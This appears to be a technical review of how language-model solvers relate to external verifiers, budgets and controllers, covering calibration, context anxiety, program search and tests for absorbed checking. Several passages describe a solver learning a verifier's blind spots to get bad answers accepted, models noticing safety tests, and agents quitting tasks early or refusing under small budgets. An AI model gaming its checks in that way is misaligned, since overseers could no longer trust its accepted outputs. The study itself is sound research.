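The agent learned to do a controller's job without having a controller. Recognizing hard levels cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the pacing disappears after six steps of standing still, even though the level looks exactly the same. Something in the network's state must have changed during those steps. It could be the quality of the plan or just a count of the steps since the level began, but the plans are poor at the start of circles, which favors plan quality.

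If an unfinished plan triggers the agent's pacing in circles, the agent has a small self-model, since information about its own state guides its behavior. That self-model need not include an estimate of success, because a signal that the plan is incomplete would be enough to explain the pacing. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of how good each possible plan was and did not find one.

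### Difficulty or ability

A language model's estimate of its own success may only track how hard a problem is, which would be a simpler explanation than a self-model. The same explanation was possible for the confidence that RLCR trains solvers to state. Zhang, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may partly reflect difficulty.

An example with two solvers shows how misleading a good score can be. Suppose A and B attempt the same 1,000 problems.

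| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 500 | 200 |
| A wrong | 50 | 250 |

An estimate could contain only the number of solvers who will succeed on each problem (two, one or none), not which ones. It would still predict A's success with a discrimination of 0.98, higher than any probe in the earlier table. But it would give the same value for all 250 problems that exactly one solver solves, so its discrimination on those problems would be 0.5. An estimate of A's own success would be higher on the 200 problems that only A solves than on the 50 that only B solves. Researchers should therefore test the estimate on the problems that only one solver solves.

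A probe may learn where a solver's ability ends from the labels researchers supply rather than from the solver's activations. Suppose solvers A and B find the same problems hard, but A solves the easiest 700 and B the easiest 550. The activations of both might contain only a problem's place in the order of difficulty. A probe fitted to A's results would still learn a cutoff at 700, a probe fitted to B's results would learn one at 550, and both would predict perfectly.

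One way to avoid this problem is to look at behavior that can be observed without a fitted probe, such as declining to answer. On the 150 problems that only A can solve, A should answer and B should decline. Another way is to fit a second probe that predicts A's success from B's activations after B has read the same text. If this probe works as well as the one fitted to A's own activations, the information they use is mostly about the problems.

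Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence predicted GPT-4o's decisions to decline to answer far better than question difficulty did. They measured difficulty as GPT-4o's own average accuracy over 20 runs, with the options in a different order each time. The comparison therefore suggests that confidence contains information about the particular attempt, but it can't separate how hard a question is for models in general from how hard it is for GPT-4o.

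### Whether a model predicts itself best

*Looking Inward* (2024) compares two models in this way, though for behavior in general rather than success. The researchers fine-tuned one model, M1, to predict how it would respond in hypothetical situations, and a stronger model, M2, on the same facts about M1. They then asked both how M1 would respond in situations that neither had trained on. If M1 had only learned patterns from the training examples, M2 should have predicted M1's responses at least as well as M1 did. The paper reports that M1 predicted them better.

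In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned M1 to behave differently, without giving it any examples of predicting the new behavior. Its predictions then matched its new behavior rather than its old behavior. A model that had memorized facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behavior.

This is better evidence of information about the self than any probe result, because M2 is the control that the probe studies lack. Still, M1 may have an advantage that requires no stored description of itself, because it can predict its own response by running part of the computation that would produce it, and M2 can't. A solver might estimate its success in a similar way, by starting on a problem and judging its progress. That estimate would be about this solver, but it might exist only during the attempt.

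Researchers could learn more by using the same design to test predictions of success. They could train A and a stronger solver, B, on a record of which problems A gets right, then compare their predictions on new problems. If A predicted better, difficulty alone could not explain its advantage.

### How much was there before reinforcement learning

Language models had some of this information before reasoning models were trained on outcomes. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues found that language models could mostly judge whether their own proposed answers were correct. Later training does not guarantee this skill. When Zhang, Fu and colleagues asked GPT-oss-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to judge its own answers, it rejected 46% of its wrong answers and 57% of its right ones. Their classifier, which used the same model's activations,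 flagged 99% of the problems the model got wrong and 1% of those it got right.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues probed the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama solver that had learned from R1's outputs, without any outcome-based reinforcement learning of its own. The probe predicted correctness much better than a probe on an ordinary Llama model of the same size that had not trained on long reasoning. Imitation seems to have been enough to give the solver this information about correctness, although R1 had learned to write those outputs through reinforcement learning. The comparison is uneven because the ordinary model wrote short solutions, and a long solution gives the probe more text to draw on.

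Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the value axis comes from a model's first training on text or from later stages. But they found that after the later training, narrowly specified requests, such as extracting a figure from a document, scored higher on the axis, and politically sensitive ones scored lower. The base model did not show these differences. Researchers could trace the axis's origin more directly by giving the same written solutions to copies of one model saved before, during and after reinforcement learning, and fitting a separate probe to each copy.

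## What budgets, rejections and confidence scores tell a solver about itself

A solver can also learn about itself from the signals it gets back. The opening mathematics example included none, so the fourth attempt began with the same text as the first. If the controller had added "your last three answers were rejected", the solver could have inferred that it was bad at this problem, or that something was checking its work.

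### How much a signal can carry

One bit of information settles a question with two equally likely answers. A message that can take *N* values carries at most log₂ *N* bits, so an accept-or-reject verdict carries at most 1 bit, a ten-level score 3.3, and a countdown with 200,000 steps 17.6. A message carries this maximum only if every value was equally likely beforehand. If a verifier accepts 95% of answers, each verdict carries 0.29 bits on average.

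Little of this information is necessarily about the solver. A solver that was given its starting budget and could count its own text exactly could calculate every later number in the countdown. Only the starting budget would be new information, at most 1.6 bits if it has three possible values. Real solvers can't count that precisely, so reminders are useful, but they give the solver no information about its ability.

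How much a solver can learn about its ability from a rejection depends on how much its chance of success varies between problems. If it has a 30% chance on every attempt at any problem, a rejection from a perfect verifier doesn't change its chance on the next attempt. If it always solves 30% of problems and never solves the rest, a rejection means that further attempts at the same problem will also fail.

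A score may give the solver no new information. Cao and colleagues' controller gave each retry the solver's own earlier confidence scores, which only repeated judgments the solver had made. A separate classifier can add information. In mathematics, Damani and colleagues' classifier distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than their solver's stated confidence did. A score can also summarize a long record. At 70% accuracy, a solver needs about 84 verdicts to estimate its accuracy with a standard error of 5 percentage points (0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.05²), but a controller that has kept count could send it that estimate in one message.

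### What nine verdicts are worth

Suppose a solver's initial belief about its accuracy is Beta(7, 3). This distribution weights possible accuracies as if the solver had already given seven right answers and three wrong ones. Its mean is 7 ÷ 10, or 0.70.

Each acceptance adds 1 to the first number and each rejection adds 1 to the second. After 4 acceptances and 5 rejections, the belief is Beta(11, 8), and its mean has fallen to 11 ÷ 19, or 0.58. The standard deviation has only fallen from 0.14 to 0.11, so an accuracy of 0.70 is still quite plausible.

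A solver learns about its ability slowly from verdicts, because most of the information in each one is about whether a single answer was right. Under the starting belief, the first verdict carries 0.88 bits, of which only about 0.07 bits concern the solver's overall accuracy.

The calculation also assumes that the verifier never errs. If the solver's estimate accounted for a verifier that rejects a fifth of correct answers, it would attribute some of the five rejections to verifier error. The same nine verdicts would then lower its mean only to about 0.66.

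### A weaker solver or a stricter verifier

The solver usually doesn't know its verifier's error rate. Suppose that over thousands of problems the verifier accepts 56% of its answers. The solver may be right 56% of the time and have a perfect verifier, or it may be right 70% of the time and have a verifier that rejects a fifth of its right answers and all of its wrong ones (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56). With the less reliable verifier in the opening example, which accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the same rate would mean the solver is right 51% of the time. More verdicts of the same kind would make the 56% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show which of these cases is true.

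Other signals could separate these explanations. The table shows what two of them predict, assuming that the strict verifier makes its errors at random.

| Further signal | Right 56% of the time, perfect verifier | Right 70% of the time, strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an answer the solver knows is right | Always accepted | Accepted 80% of the time |
| New verdict on a rejected answer | Never accepted | Accepted 25% of the time |
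| Verdicts from two separate verifiers of the same kind | Never disagree | Disagree on 22% of answers |

The solver learns nothing by resubmitting a rejected answer if the verifier makes the same error every time, as most practical verifiers do. It learns more from answers it can confirm itself. If the solver substitutes its solution into the equation and the two sides match, but the verifier still rejects the solution, the verifier is probably wrong. A written reason for the rejection also helps, because the solver can check whether its answer has the stated fault.

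The problems may also have become harder. To tell whether they have, the solver would need to know how often the verifier accepts other solvers' answers to the same problems.

Verifiers can become stricter while the solver stays the same. An engineer at Anthropic built a system in which one copy of Claude wrote software and another tested it, graded it and returned a critique. In early runs, the tester found real faults but rated them as minor and approved the work. The engineer revised the tester's instructions several times until the grading seemed reasonable. If the copy writing the software had used its grades to measure its own ability, that ability would have seemed to fall with each revision.

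### Signs of an overseer

A solver can also learn from a verdict that something is judging its answers, and a series of verdicts can reveal what the verifier misses. If the verifier keeps accepting answers with extra roots, a solver that can recognize the error can infer that the verifier doesn't check for extra roots. The solver could use this information about the verifier to get bad answers accepted.

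A solver may still suspect an overseer when verdicts and budgets are removed from its input. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports on Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, the model showed that it thought it was being tested, especially when the scenario was strange.

### How models respond to rejection

Real models don't reliably update in line with the Beta calculation. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined six small models that had called a software tool and received an error message. All six became more likely to write the same call again. When each model wrote its most probable continuation, it produced exactly the failed call in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call in the input, since the effect was nearly the same when a neutral reply replaced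 the error message. The models could sometimes use the error message, but their tendency to copy the call was much stronger.

Other models overreact to criticism. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compared models' changes in confidence with those of an ideal reasoner. Advice against a model's answer moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it about 1.1 times as far. A solver with this bias would underestimate itself after a mix of acceptances and rejections, even if the verifier made no mistakes.

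Feedback can also make a model less confident without making it better at judging which of its answers are right. In the memory experiments of *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), corrections lowered the models' stated confidence, but their confidence on an item did not depend significantly on whether they had got it right.

### Learning from failed contracts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models could learn about their abilities from verdicts on their work within a single conversation. Each model played a software contractor and received nine programming tasks, one at a time. For each task, it stated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. It earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. The earlier tasks, decisions and results stayed in the input, but the model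 never learned whether it would have succeeded at the tasks it declined.

The researchers chose 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. For two models released later, they replaced the tasks that didn't fit. They built one nine-contract sequence for each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable contracts, so each contract had a 50% chance of being solvable. On average, a model that accepted every contract would earn nothing, and one that accepted only the solvable ones would earn 50 cents per contract.

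All the models remained overconfident, but some became much more selective. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became somewhat less confident and declined many more contracts, accepting only about half by the fifth contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Profits rose most for the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. More capable models tended to learn better, though Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

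The models became only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, so most of the higher profit came from accepting fewer contracts. Average profit per contract is half the difference between the share of solvable tasks a model accepts and the share of unsolvable tasks it accepts. Suppose a model is highly confident about 65% of the solvable tasks and 35% of the unsolvable ones. It earns nothing if it accepts every contract, but 15 cents per contract if it accepts only those it is highly confident about, even though its judgment of the tasks has not improved.

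Risk aversion made the models even more selective. When gains and losses are equal, a contractor who cares only about average profit accepts any task with more than a 50% chance of success. Sonnet 3.5 put its average chance of success well above 50% but declined about half the contracts. Barkan and colleagues estimated that every model was risk-averse, so a small drop in stated confidence could cause a large drop in acceptances. They also found the decisions approximately rational given the models' stated chances of success. The test was lenient because they fitted each model's acceptance threshold to its own decisions, and a very low threshold will fit a model that accepts nearly everything.

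The models' profits may overstate how much they learned about themselves. The instructions included the statement that accepting a contract and failing "indicates that you were overconfident", so the models didn't have to make much of that inference themselves. And since the 512 sequences covered every pattern, a run of failures didn't make the next contract any more likely to be unsolvable, so the useful lesson was that about half of these contracts were unsolvable.

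The experiment also cannot separate a model's knowledge of its own ability from its knowledge of which tasks are hard for language models, because either all the models could do a given task or none could.

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models up to 70 tool calls to repair real software. After every call, each model was shown how many calls it had used and estimated its chance of success, but it received no verdict on its work. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Most of the models did not estimate their chances realistically, even though they could see their remaining budget and their own progress.

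### A countdown in the input

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive a countdown of their *context window*, the amount of text a model can handle at once. According to Anthropic's documentation, they receive the total at the start, normally 200,000 tokens, and the number of tokens used and remaining after each tool call. Anthropic says it trained Claude to use this information to keep working until the end of a task instead of guessing how much room is left.

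Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes nearly the opposite. Cognition had to redesign Devin, its coding agent, because the new model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was near its context limit, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this *context anxiety*. Instructions at the start of the prompt weren't enough to prevent it, so the company repeated them at the end.

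A larger stated window worked better. Cognition turned on a test version of Sonnet 4.5 with a million-token window but still stopped it at 200,000 tokens. After 150,000 tokens, the model appeared to have 85% of its window left, instead of the 25% it would have had with the standard window. It behaved normally with this setup.

Cognition reported this observation without publishing measurements of the problem or of how well the change worked. If the account is right, the model's behavior depended on the limit it believed it had, not the one Cognition enforced. That belief counts as a small self-model, but an outside module could change it by changing a number.

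Cognition also found that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that its wrong estimates were very precise. The company didn't explain how this could happen when the input included a countdown.

Anthropic later reported that Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up work early in the same way in its tests. Replacing earlier text with a summary wasn't enough to stop this, so the engineers had the software clear the context window and start a new agent with notes from the old one. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behavior was gone when they used the same software with Claude Opus 4.5. These reports don't include measurements either. Anthropic now gives many of its models a million-token window as standard.

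### Newer countdowns and later tests

A newer countdown covers a whole task, including thinking, tool calls and their results. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes it as a test feature for several models released after Opus 4.6. The model sees the number of tokens left, but the developer doesn't. The budget is advisory, unlike the hard limit on each response.

The documentation describes two ways the number can mislead Claude. If a developer's software resends the whole conversation and also subtracts the tokens already used from the budget, the countdown falls too fast and Claude finishes early. If the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming, Claude may refuse the task or do only part of it. A developer could mistake either result for a lack of ability.

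*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured context anxiety with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the largest puzzles, with 12 disks, needed 4,095 moves, which still fit within the models' limits. The study used a panel of language models to find failures in which a solver stopped without finishing and its output described the task as too much for it.

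Such failures made up 10.7% of Sonnet 4.5's total, compared with 73.4% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66.3% for DeepSeek-R1. Cognition had called Sonnet 4.5 the first model it had seen that was aware of its context window, so models evidently don't need a countdown to give up for this reason. The test also differs from Cognition's case, in which a model took shortcuts late in a long programming session. Igbinedion and colleagues did not test whether a larger stated window helps.

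After each attempt, the researchers asked the model how many tokens the solution had required. Models that had expressed context anxiety overestimated by about 24%, and the others underestimated by 19%. With the model and number of disks held constant, accuracy was 15 points lower when models expressed context anxiety. These results don't show that wrong estimates made the models give up, because the researchers asked for the estimates afterward.

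Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, tested newer models with real limits. Each model received a reading of how full its context window was and could replace parts of its history with a summary to free up space. At a limit of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 usually gave its final answer after the first warning, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro usually summarized and continued. On 90 questions about government finances, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 56% when it managed its own window and 21% when software summarized automatically.

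The instructions strongly affected when the models summarized. When told to wait until the window was 85% full, Kimi first summarized at about 84% of a 128,000-token limit. Without that instruction, it started at 29%. Opus almost never summarized with the instruction, but typically started at 16% without it. At limits of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower when they started early than when summarizing was automatic. Opus and GPT had no comparable loss.

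Devoto and colleagues suggest that length penalties in training may have taught some models to save tokens even when they have room. They did not test this explanation, though Kimi's developers did use such penalties. If it is right, the early summaries are partly a general policy learned in training, which the model follows regardless of what the display shows.

### Learning in one conversation and learning through training

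The models' weights stayed fixed in Barkan and colleagues' experiment, so a model that had become cautious by the ninth contract began the next sequence as overconfident as before. Showing a model its remaining budget can still change its behavior within a conversation. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), web-search agents that could see their remaining budget chose different strategies depending on whether it was high or low. In one example where Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't see its budget, it used up its searches by brute force and answered wrongly.

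Training can reward a solver for drawing such inferences, but the solver may learn an easier way to earn the reward. A solver trained for profit on Barkan and colleagues' contracts could learn to lower its confidence after failures. But it would earn more by being selective from the first contract on, because earlier results don't predict the next one. To reward learning from verdicts, developers would have to vary something that the verdicts reveal, such as problem difficulty or verifier strictness, from one conversation to the next.

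Training can store facts that stay the same in the solver's weights. If the solver's estimate of 0.70 in the earlier example had rested on 1,000 results instead of ten, the nine verdicts would have lowered it only to 0.698. A solver that has learned its usual accuracy through training should barely lower its estimate after a few rejections, unless it has reason to think the problems have changed.

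Budgets change from task to task, so training has more reason to teach a solver to read them. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the prompt tells an agent after each step how many tokens that step used and how many are left. The agent must then state how many tokens its next step will use and keep to that number. By comparing its plan with what it used, the agent can learn whether it tends to overrun, which a countdown alone doesn't show.

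Predicting how much budget a task will need seems partly separate from being good at the task. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five leading agents predict at each step how much more budget they would need and give an alert if they were unlikely to finish. The correlation between an agent's strength and its awareness of its budget was only about 0.35. Stopping early saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed attempts, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning improved the agents' stopping and alerts.

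Igbinedion and colleagues also used training to reduce context anxiety. They fine-tuned GPT-oss-20B on reasoning that solved the Tower of Hanoi and contained no complaints about lack of room. On five-disk puzzles, a size left out of the training, the share of attempts with such complaints fell from 28% to 12%, and accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, or about two more puzzles out of 30. Fine-tuning on all correct reasoning, including attempts with complaints, lowered accuracy to 46.7%, so excluding the complaints mattered. But the training examples didn't show how much room the model had or how much a puzzle would need, so the model may have become more persistent without learning anything about its limits.

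## Ways to keep the checker and controller outside the solver, and their costs

To keep checking and stopping outside the solver, developers have to limit both what the solver learns in training and what the other modules put in its input. Most methods limit only one of these.

### Freezing the solver and hiding its rejections

A frozen solver can't learn from new verdicts by updating its weights. It can still respond to returned signals, and it keeps whatever it learned before the freeze. It may have learned a lot, because many current models go through outcome-based reinforcement learning before anyone builds a controller around them. Freezing also means that all improvement has to come from the outside search. Even after a thousand failed attempts at a problem, the solver is no better at it on the next attempt unless its input has changed.

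The controller can restrict the input too, by discarding each rejected answer and restarting from the original prompt. The solver then never sees that it failed, but it may repeat its mistakes. Suppose a problem has three plausible methods, only one of which works, and the solver picks each a third of the time. Three attempts without feedback include the right method 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³). With feedback, a solver that avoided every failed method would always reach the right one by the third attempt. Real solvers use feedback less well. The models in *Feedback That Backfires* became more likely to repeat a call after seeing it fail, so a fresh start might have worked better for them.

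Hiding rejections from the solver only keeps them out of its input. If developers later fine-tune the solver on its accepted answers, as in STaR, the checker's verdicts still affect its weights.

### Random budgets

A solver trained under a fixed limit can learn to finish just inside it. Developers can prevent this by drawing a new limit for each attempt and hiding it from the solver.

The earlier solver gets 50% of problems right after 1,000 tokens, 68% after 2,000, 75% after 3,000 and 77% after 4,000. Suppose the limit is equally likely to be any of these four lengths, and late answers count as wrong. The solver then does best by always finishing at 2,000 tokens, which meets the limit three times in four and gives 51% accuracy (0.75 × 68%). If the prompt stated the limit, the solver could use all of it and average 67.5%. Hiding the limit therefore lowers average accuracy by 16.5 points,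 and the solver still learns a blanket policy, based on the range of limits instead of a single limit.

The controller can avoid most of this loss by prompting the solver for its best answer so far when time runs out. Training then doesn't reward the solver for planning when to stop, because more reasoning can only help, and the controller still decides when to stop. This wastes tokens on easy problems unless the controller can detect on its own when the solver has finished. Excluding cut-off answers from the update also weakens the limit's influence on training, but several teams found that answers then grew longer.

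### Rewarding steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun, in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), contrasted systems trained on final results with systems whose individual reasoning steps people can understand and supervise. Unlike an outcome reward, a step reward depends on whether a judge finds each step sound before the outcome is known.

This makes it harder for a solver to learn steps that work only because of their later effects, such as wording that gets a bad answer past the final check. By 2021, Byrnes had come to see that kind of learning as the important danger. But rewarding steps does little to stop the solver from learning to do the judge's work itself. A 20-step solution gets 20 verdicts instead of one, so training can teach the solver the judge's preferences, including its mistakes, in more detail. If the judge approves of double-checking, the solver will learn to double-check.

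Judging steps is also expensive, and even a low error rate adds up over many steps. A judge that wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps will find fault with 33% of flawless 20-step solutions (1 − 0.98²⁰). It may also reject an odd-looking substitution that solves the problem ten lines later. Developers could train the judge to predict whether the attempt will succeed, but then the step reward would be a forecast of the outcome, and the solver would again learn to do whatever leads to success.

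### Training on another model's answers

Training a solver only on a stronger model's accepted answers keeps information about the solver's own failures out of training, because the verdicts used to select those answers are about the stronger model. Suppose the stronger model solves 70 out of 100 problems and the solver can solve only 30. The solver trains on all 70 solutions, and nothing in them marks the 40 that are beyond it. As a result, the solver may learn a level of confidence that is justified only for the stronger model.

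A solver trained on a better model's text can still learn any checking and stopping in that text, as Ganguly and colleagues' solvers did. Developers could remove those parts and keep only the final answers, but in the same experiments the solver trained that way was much less accurate. The method also requires a better model to learn from.

### Frozen and trained models in program search

In program search, a language model writes programs, an evaluator runs and scores them, and a controller chooses which earlier programs to put in the next prompt. Researchers have run very similar systems with and without training the model, so comparing the results shows fairly directly how much performance is lost by keeping the model's weights fixed.

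In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced *FunSearch*. Its model, Codey, stayed frozen while it wrote about a million programs. The controller discarded programs that ran too long or gave invalid output. It put two surviving programs in each prompt, labeled as successive versions from lowest to highest score, and had the model write the next version. The model could infer that later versions were better, but its prompts contained no scores and no record of rejected programs. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line, larger than any previously known.

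AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, also leaves the model's weights unchanged but gives the model more information. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes prompts that contain earlier programs with their numerical scores. The system needed thousands of samples where FunSearch had needed millions, but it also used stronger models and edited whole files, so the extra feedback may explain only part of the reduction. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the loop as improving a population of programs. The system can also store instructions that the model writes for later prompts, so a frozen model can build up advice that engineers can read or delete.

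Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, built a similar system with reinforcement learning that could be switched on or off. One task was to pack 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 2.35 over three runs with training and 2.10 without it, even though the frozen model made three times as many attempts. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the averages differed only in the fifth decimal place. On a matrix problem, the small model averaged 0.492 when frozen, with three times the attempts, and 0.481 when trained, though the best single run was a trained one. That average is an exception to Wang and colleagues' claim that training consistently won.

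They also tested whether the model had learned anything from training. They froze a copy of the small model from partway through its best training run on circles and put it back into the search. It improved programs faster than the original model and also did better on problems it had not trained on. Rewarding the model only for properly formatted edits gave no such gain on the problem they tried, so the trained copy had learned more than the format. It had apparently become better at choosing changes that raise the score, which requires only a learned preference, and the evaluator still did all the scoring.

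*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presents *TTT-Discover*, which trains OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a single problem while searching for a solution to it. A run makes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500. Because the goal is one excellent solution, the training objective gives extra weight to the best attempts instead of raising the average. The table shows the running time, in microseconds, of the fastest program found for a calculation used in predicting protein structures.

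| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Controller reuses earlier programs |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Trained model | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training cut the time by 42% when the controller also reused earlier programs, but by only 1% when it didn't. Wang and colleagues similarly found that training always from the same initial program did worse than using a frozen model with the full search. In both systems, the gain from training depended on a controller that remained outside the model. Each figure in the table comes from one run, but the differences between the larger and smaller times are too big to be explained by chance alone.

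Training did not always give the better result. On one mathematical inequality, AlphaEvolve, which uses frozen models, found a better bound than TTT-Discover, which trains its model (0.961 against 0.959, where higher is better). Because TTT-Discover's only product is the solution, developers can delete the trained weights afterward, along with anything the model learned during training.

### Training a small model beside a frozen one

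*Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two models. A small model suggests a change to an earlier program, and a larger frozen model writes the new program. Only the small model is trained on the evaluator's scores. The large model receives the earlier program and the suggestion but not the score, so it gets no direct feedback from the evaluator. The small model can still absorb the evaluator's preferences, but it is easier to replace than the large one.

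The system scored 91.89 out of 100 at packing irregular shapes with a trained 8-billion-parameter adviser and a frozen writer, the open model GLM-5.2. It scored 84.85 when the adviser was frozen too. On the protein calculation, training the adviser reduced the running time by only 2.5%.

With gpt-oss-120b as the frozen writer, the packing score was 83.19, close to the 83.72 that TTT-Discover reached by training the same model. The run cost about $120 instead of $283 because it made 3,840 attempts instead of 25,600, although each attempt cost nearly three times as much. Jiang and colleagues didn't show what TTT-Discover would have scored with as few attempts, so it's uncertain how much keeping the large model frozen lowers the score. The choice of model mattered at least as much as training here, because the completely frozen system with GLM-5.2 beat the trained gpt-oss-120b.

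### Checking while the solver reasons

A verifier can check a solver's reasoning while the solver is still writing, as *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) does with a frozen solver. At intervals, its software starts a second copy of the solver from the same text and prompts it to report the facts to be checked, such as the moves made so far in a maze. Programs test these facts against the rules while the original copy keeps writing. If they find a violation, the software discards what the original has written since the second copy started, adds the feedback, and has the solver continue. After five corrections, the system outputs "No solution".

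For customer-service tasks, a leading language model first turns a written policy into checking programs. On a set of telecom tasks, this raised the completion rate of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 32% to 87% without fine-tuning. Guided Verifier also provides feedback during reasoning, but the feedback comes from a second language model, which can be wrong in less predictable ways than a program.

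This arrangement prevents weight updates but relies heavily on returned signals. The verifier also depends partly on the solver, because a copy of the solver usually reports the facts. If that copy reports an illegal move as legal, the verifier will approve it. Bhat and colleagues avoid this problem for actions such as changing a customer's account, because software reads the command directly and can block it before it runs.

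Sometimes the software inserts the feedback into the solver's reasoning after a word such as "Wait". Anyone reading the transcript could mistake the outside verifier's correction for the solver checking itself. Developers would also have to mask the inserted text before fine-tuning a solver on such transcripts.

### One agent or several with the same budget

Splitting the work among several language models has its own drawback. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single model and a group of models the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that require several facts. The group arrangements included a planner with workers, a debate, and a panel with a skeptic.

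The groups often did better with 100 tokens, but that budget was too small for any useful reasoning. At every larger budget, the single model was best or statistically tied for best. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, a single model with 500 tokens got 39.0% right, a debate 38.0%, and a sequence of workers 37.6%.

Tran and Kiela also argue theoretically that the lowest possible error rate for a single model is no higher than for a group. Let *C* be everything available to the single model and *M* the messages that one member of a group passes to the next. Since *M* is computed from *C*, it can't contain more information about the right answer than *C* does. Any method of answering from *M* would also work from *C*, because the single model could first write out *M* and then apply the method. They add that a group may still do better if the single model uses its context badly,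 for example because the text is long or full of distractions.

The argument is about the best possible use of the information, and real solvers fall far short of that. A sudoku grid determines its solution, so no message could add information about the answer, but people still make mistakes and benefit from checking. The argument also doesn't cover a verifier that has information the solver lacks. If a program runs the solver's code and reports a crash, the report is new information, and a solver with both *C* and the report has at least as much information as before. None of the groups in the experiment included such a verifier. The results are a good reason not to replace a self-checking solver with a committee of similar models, but they provide little evidence about test programs or answer keys.

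### Whether competition favors a solver that does everything

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this general kind of separation won't last. The essay compares *tool AIs*, which only compute and leave people to decide what to do with the output, with *agent AIs*, which act on their own and also learn how to learn. Gwern expects agents to be more intelligent, efficient and economically valuable, "because all problems are reinforcement-learning problems". Choosing what to compute next, or when to stop, is an action that a system can improve by seeing the results. On this view, a solver that learns to manage its own work should outperform one that relies on fixed modules to manage it, and competition should push developers toward solvers that manage themselves.

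The program-search results partly support this. Training on the evaluator's scores usually helped, sometimes a great deal, and a developer who refuses to do it will often lose to one who does. Systems such as AlphaEvolve keep the language model frozen, but they choose and test their own experiments without human approval at each step. Each system as a whole is therefore closer to Gwern's agent than to a tool, so it isn't a counterexample.

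But the same results give developers little reason to drop the separate verifier. Training can't teach a model exactly how fast a program will run on a particular chip, but the evaluator can measure the speed by running the program. Hosseini and colleagues' verifier still helped after three rounds of training the solver, and in *Soft-SVeRL* the solver that set its own reward got worse. Rules enforced outside the solver can also block a forbidden action, however capable the solver becomes.

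Competition is therefore more likely to make developers give up the frozen solver than the separate verifier. A developer who cares only about performance would train the solver on the verifier's results and also keep the verifier running. The solver would learn to do part of the verifier's work, but the system's layout would look the same.

### Tests for absorption

Developers would have to test a solver to learn how much of the external checking and stopping it has absorbed. The four tests below are original proposals, and nobody has validated them for this purpose.

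To test whether training has moved the verifier's work into the solver, researchers would run the solver with and without the verifier, before and after training. If it has, removing the verifier should reduce accuracy less after training than before. But the loss can also shrink because the solver improved in some other way. With four independent attempts, a perfect verifier adds 46 percentage points to the accuracy of a solver that is right 30% of the time, but only 37 to one that is right 60% of the time. A stronger test would train two copies of the solver, each with a verifier that has a different known fault. If each copy makes more of the mistakes that its own verifier accepts, those preferences must have come from the verifier. This test could miss what the solver learns from anything the two verifiers have in common, including everything they both judge correctly.

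**Changing the budget without notice** can show whether a solver has absorbed its token limit. If developers train a solver with a limit of 4,000 tokens and then raise it to 16,000 without telling the solver, one that relied on the controller to cut it off will continue past 4,000, while one that has absorbed the limit will still stop near there, even on problems where more reasoning would help. Researchers should run the same test on the reference policy, because the solver may have written answers of that length before it was trained with the limit. They could also state one limit in the prompt and enforce another, to see whether the solver follows the stated limit or the one it learned in training. The test could miss a solver that recognizes the experiment from the prompt's format and adjusts its behavior.

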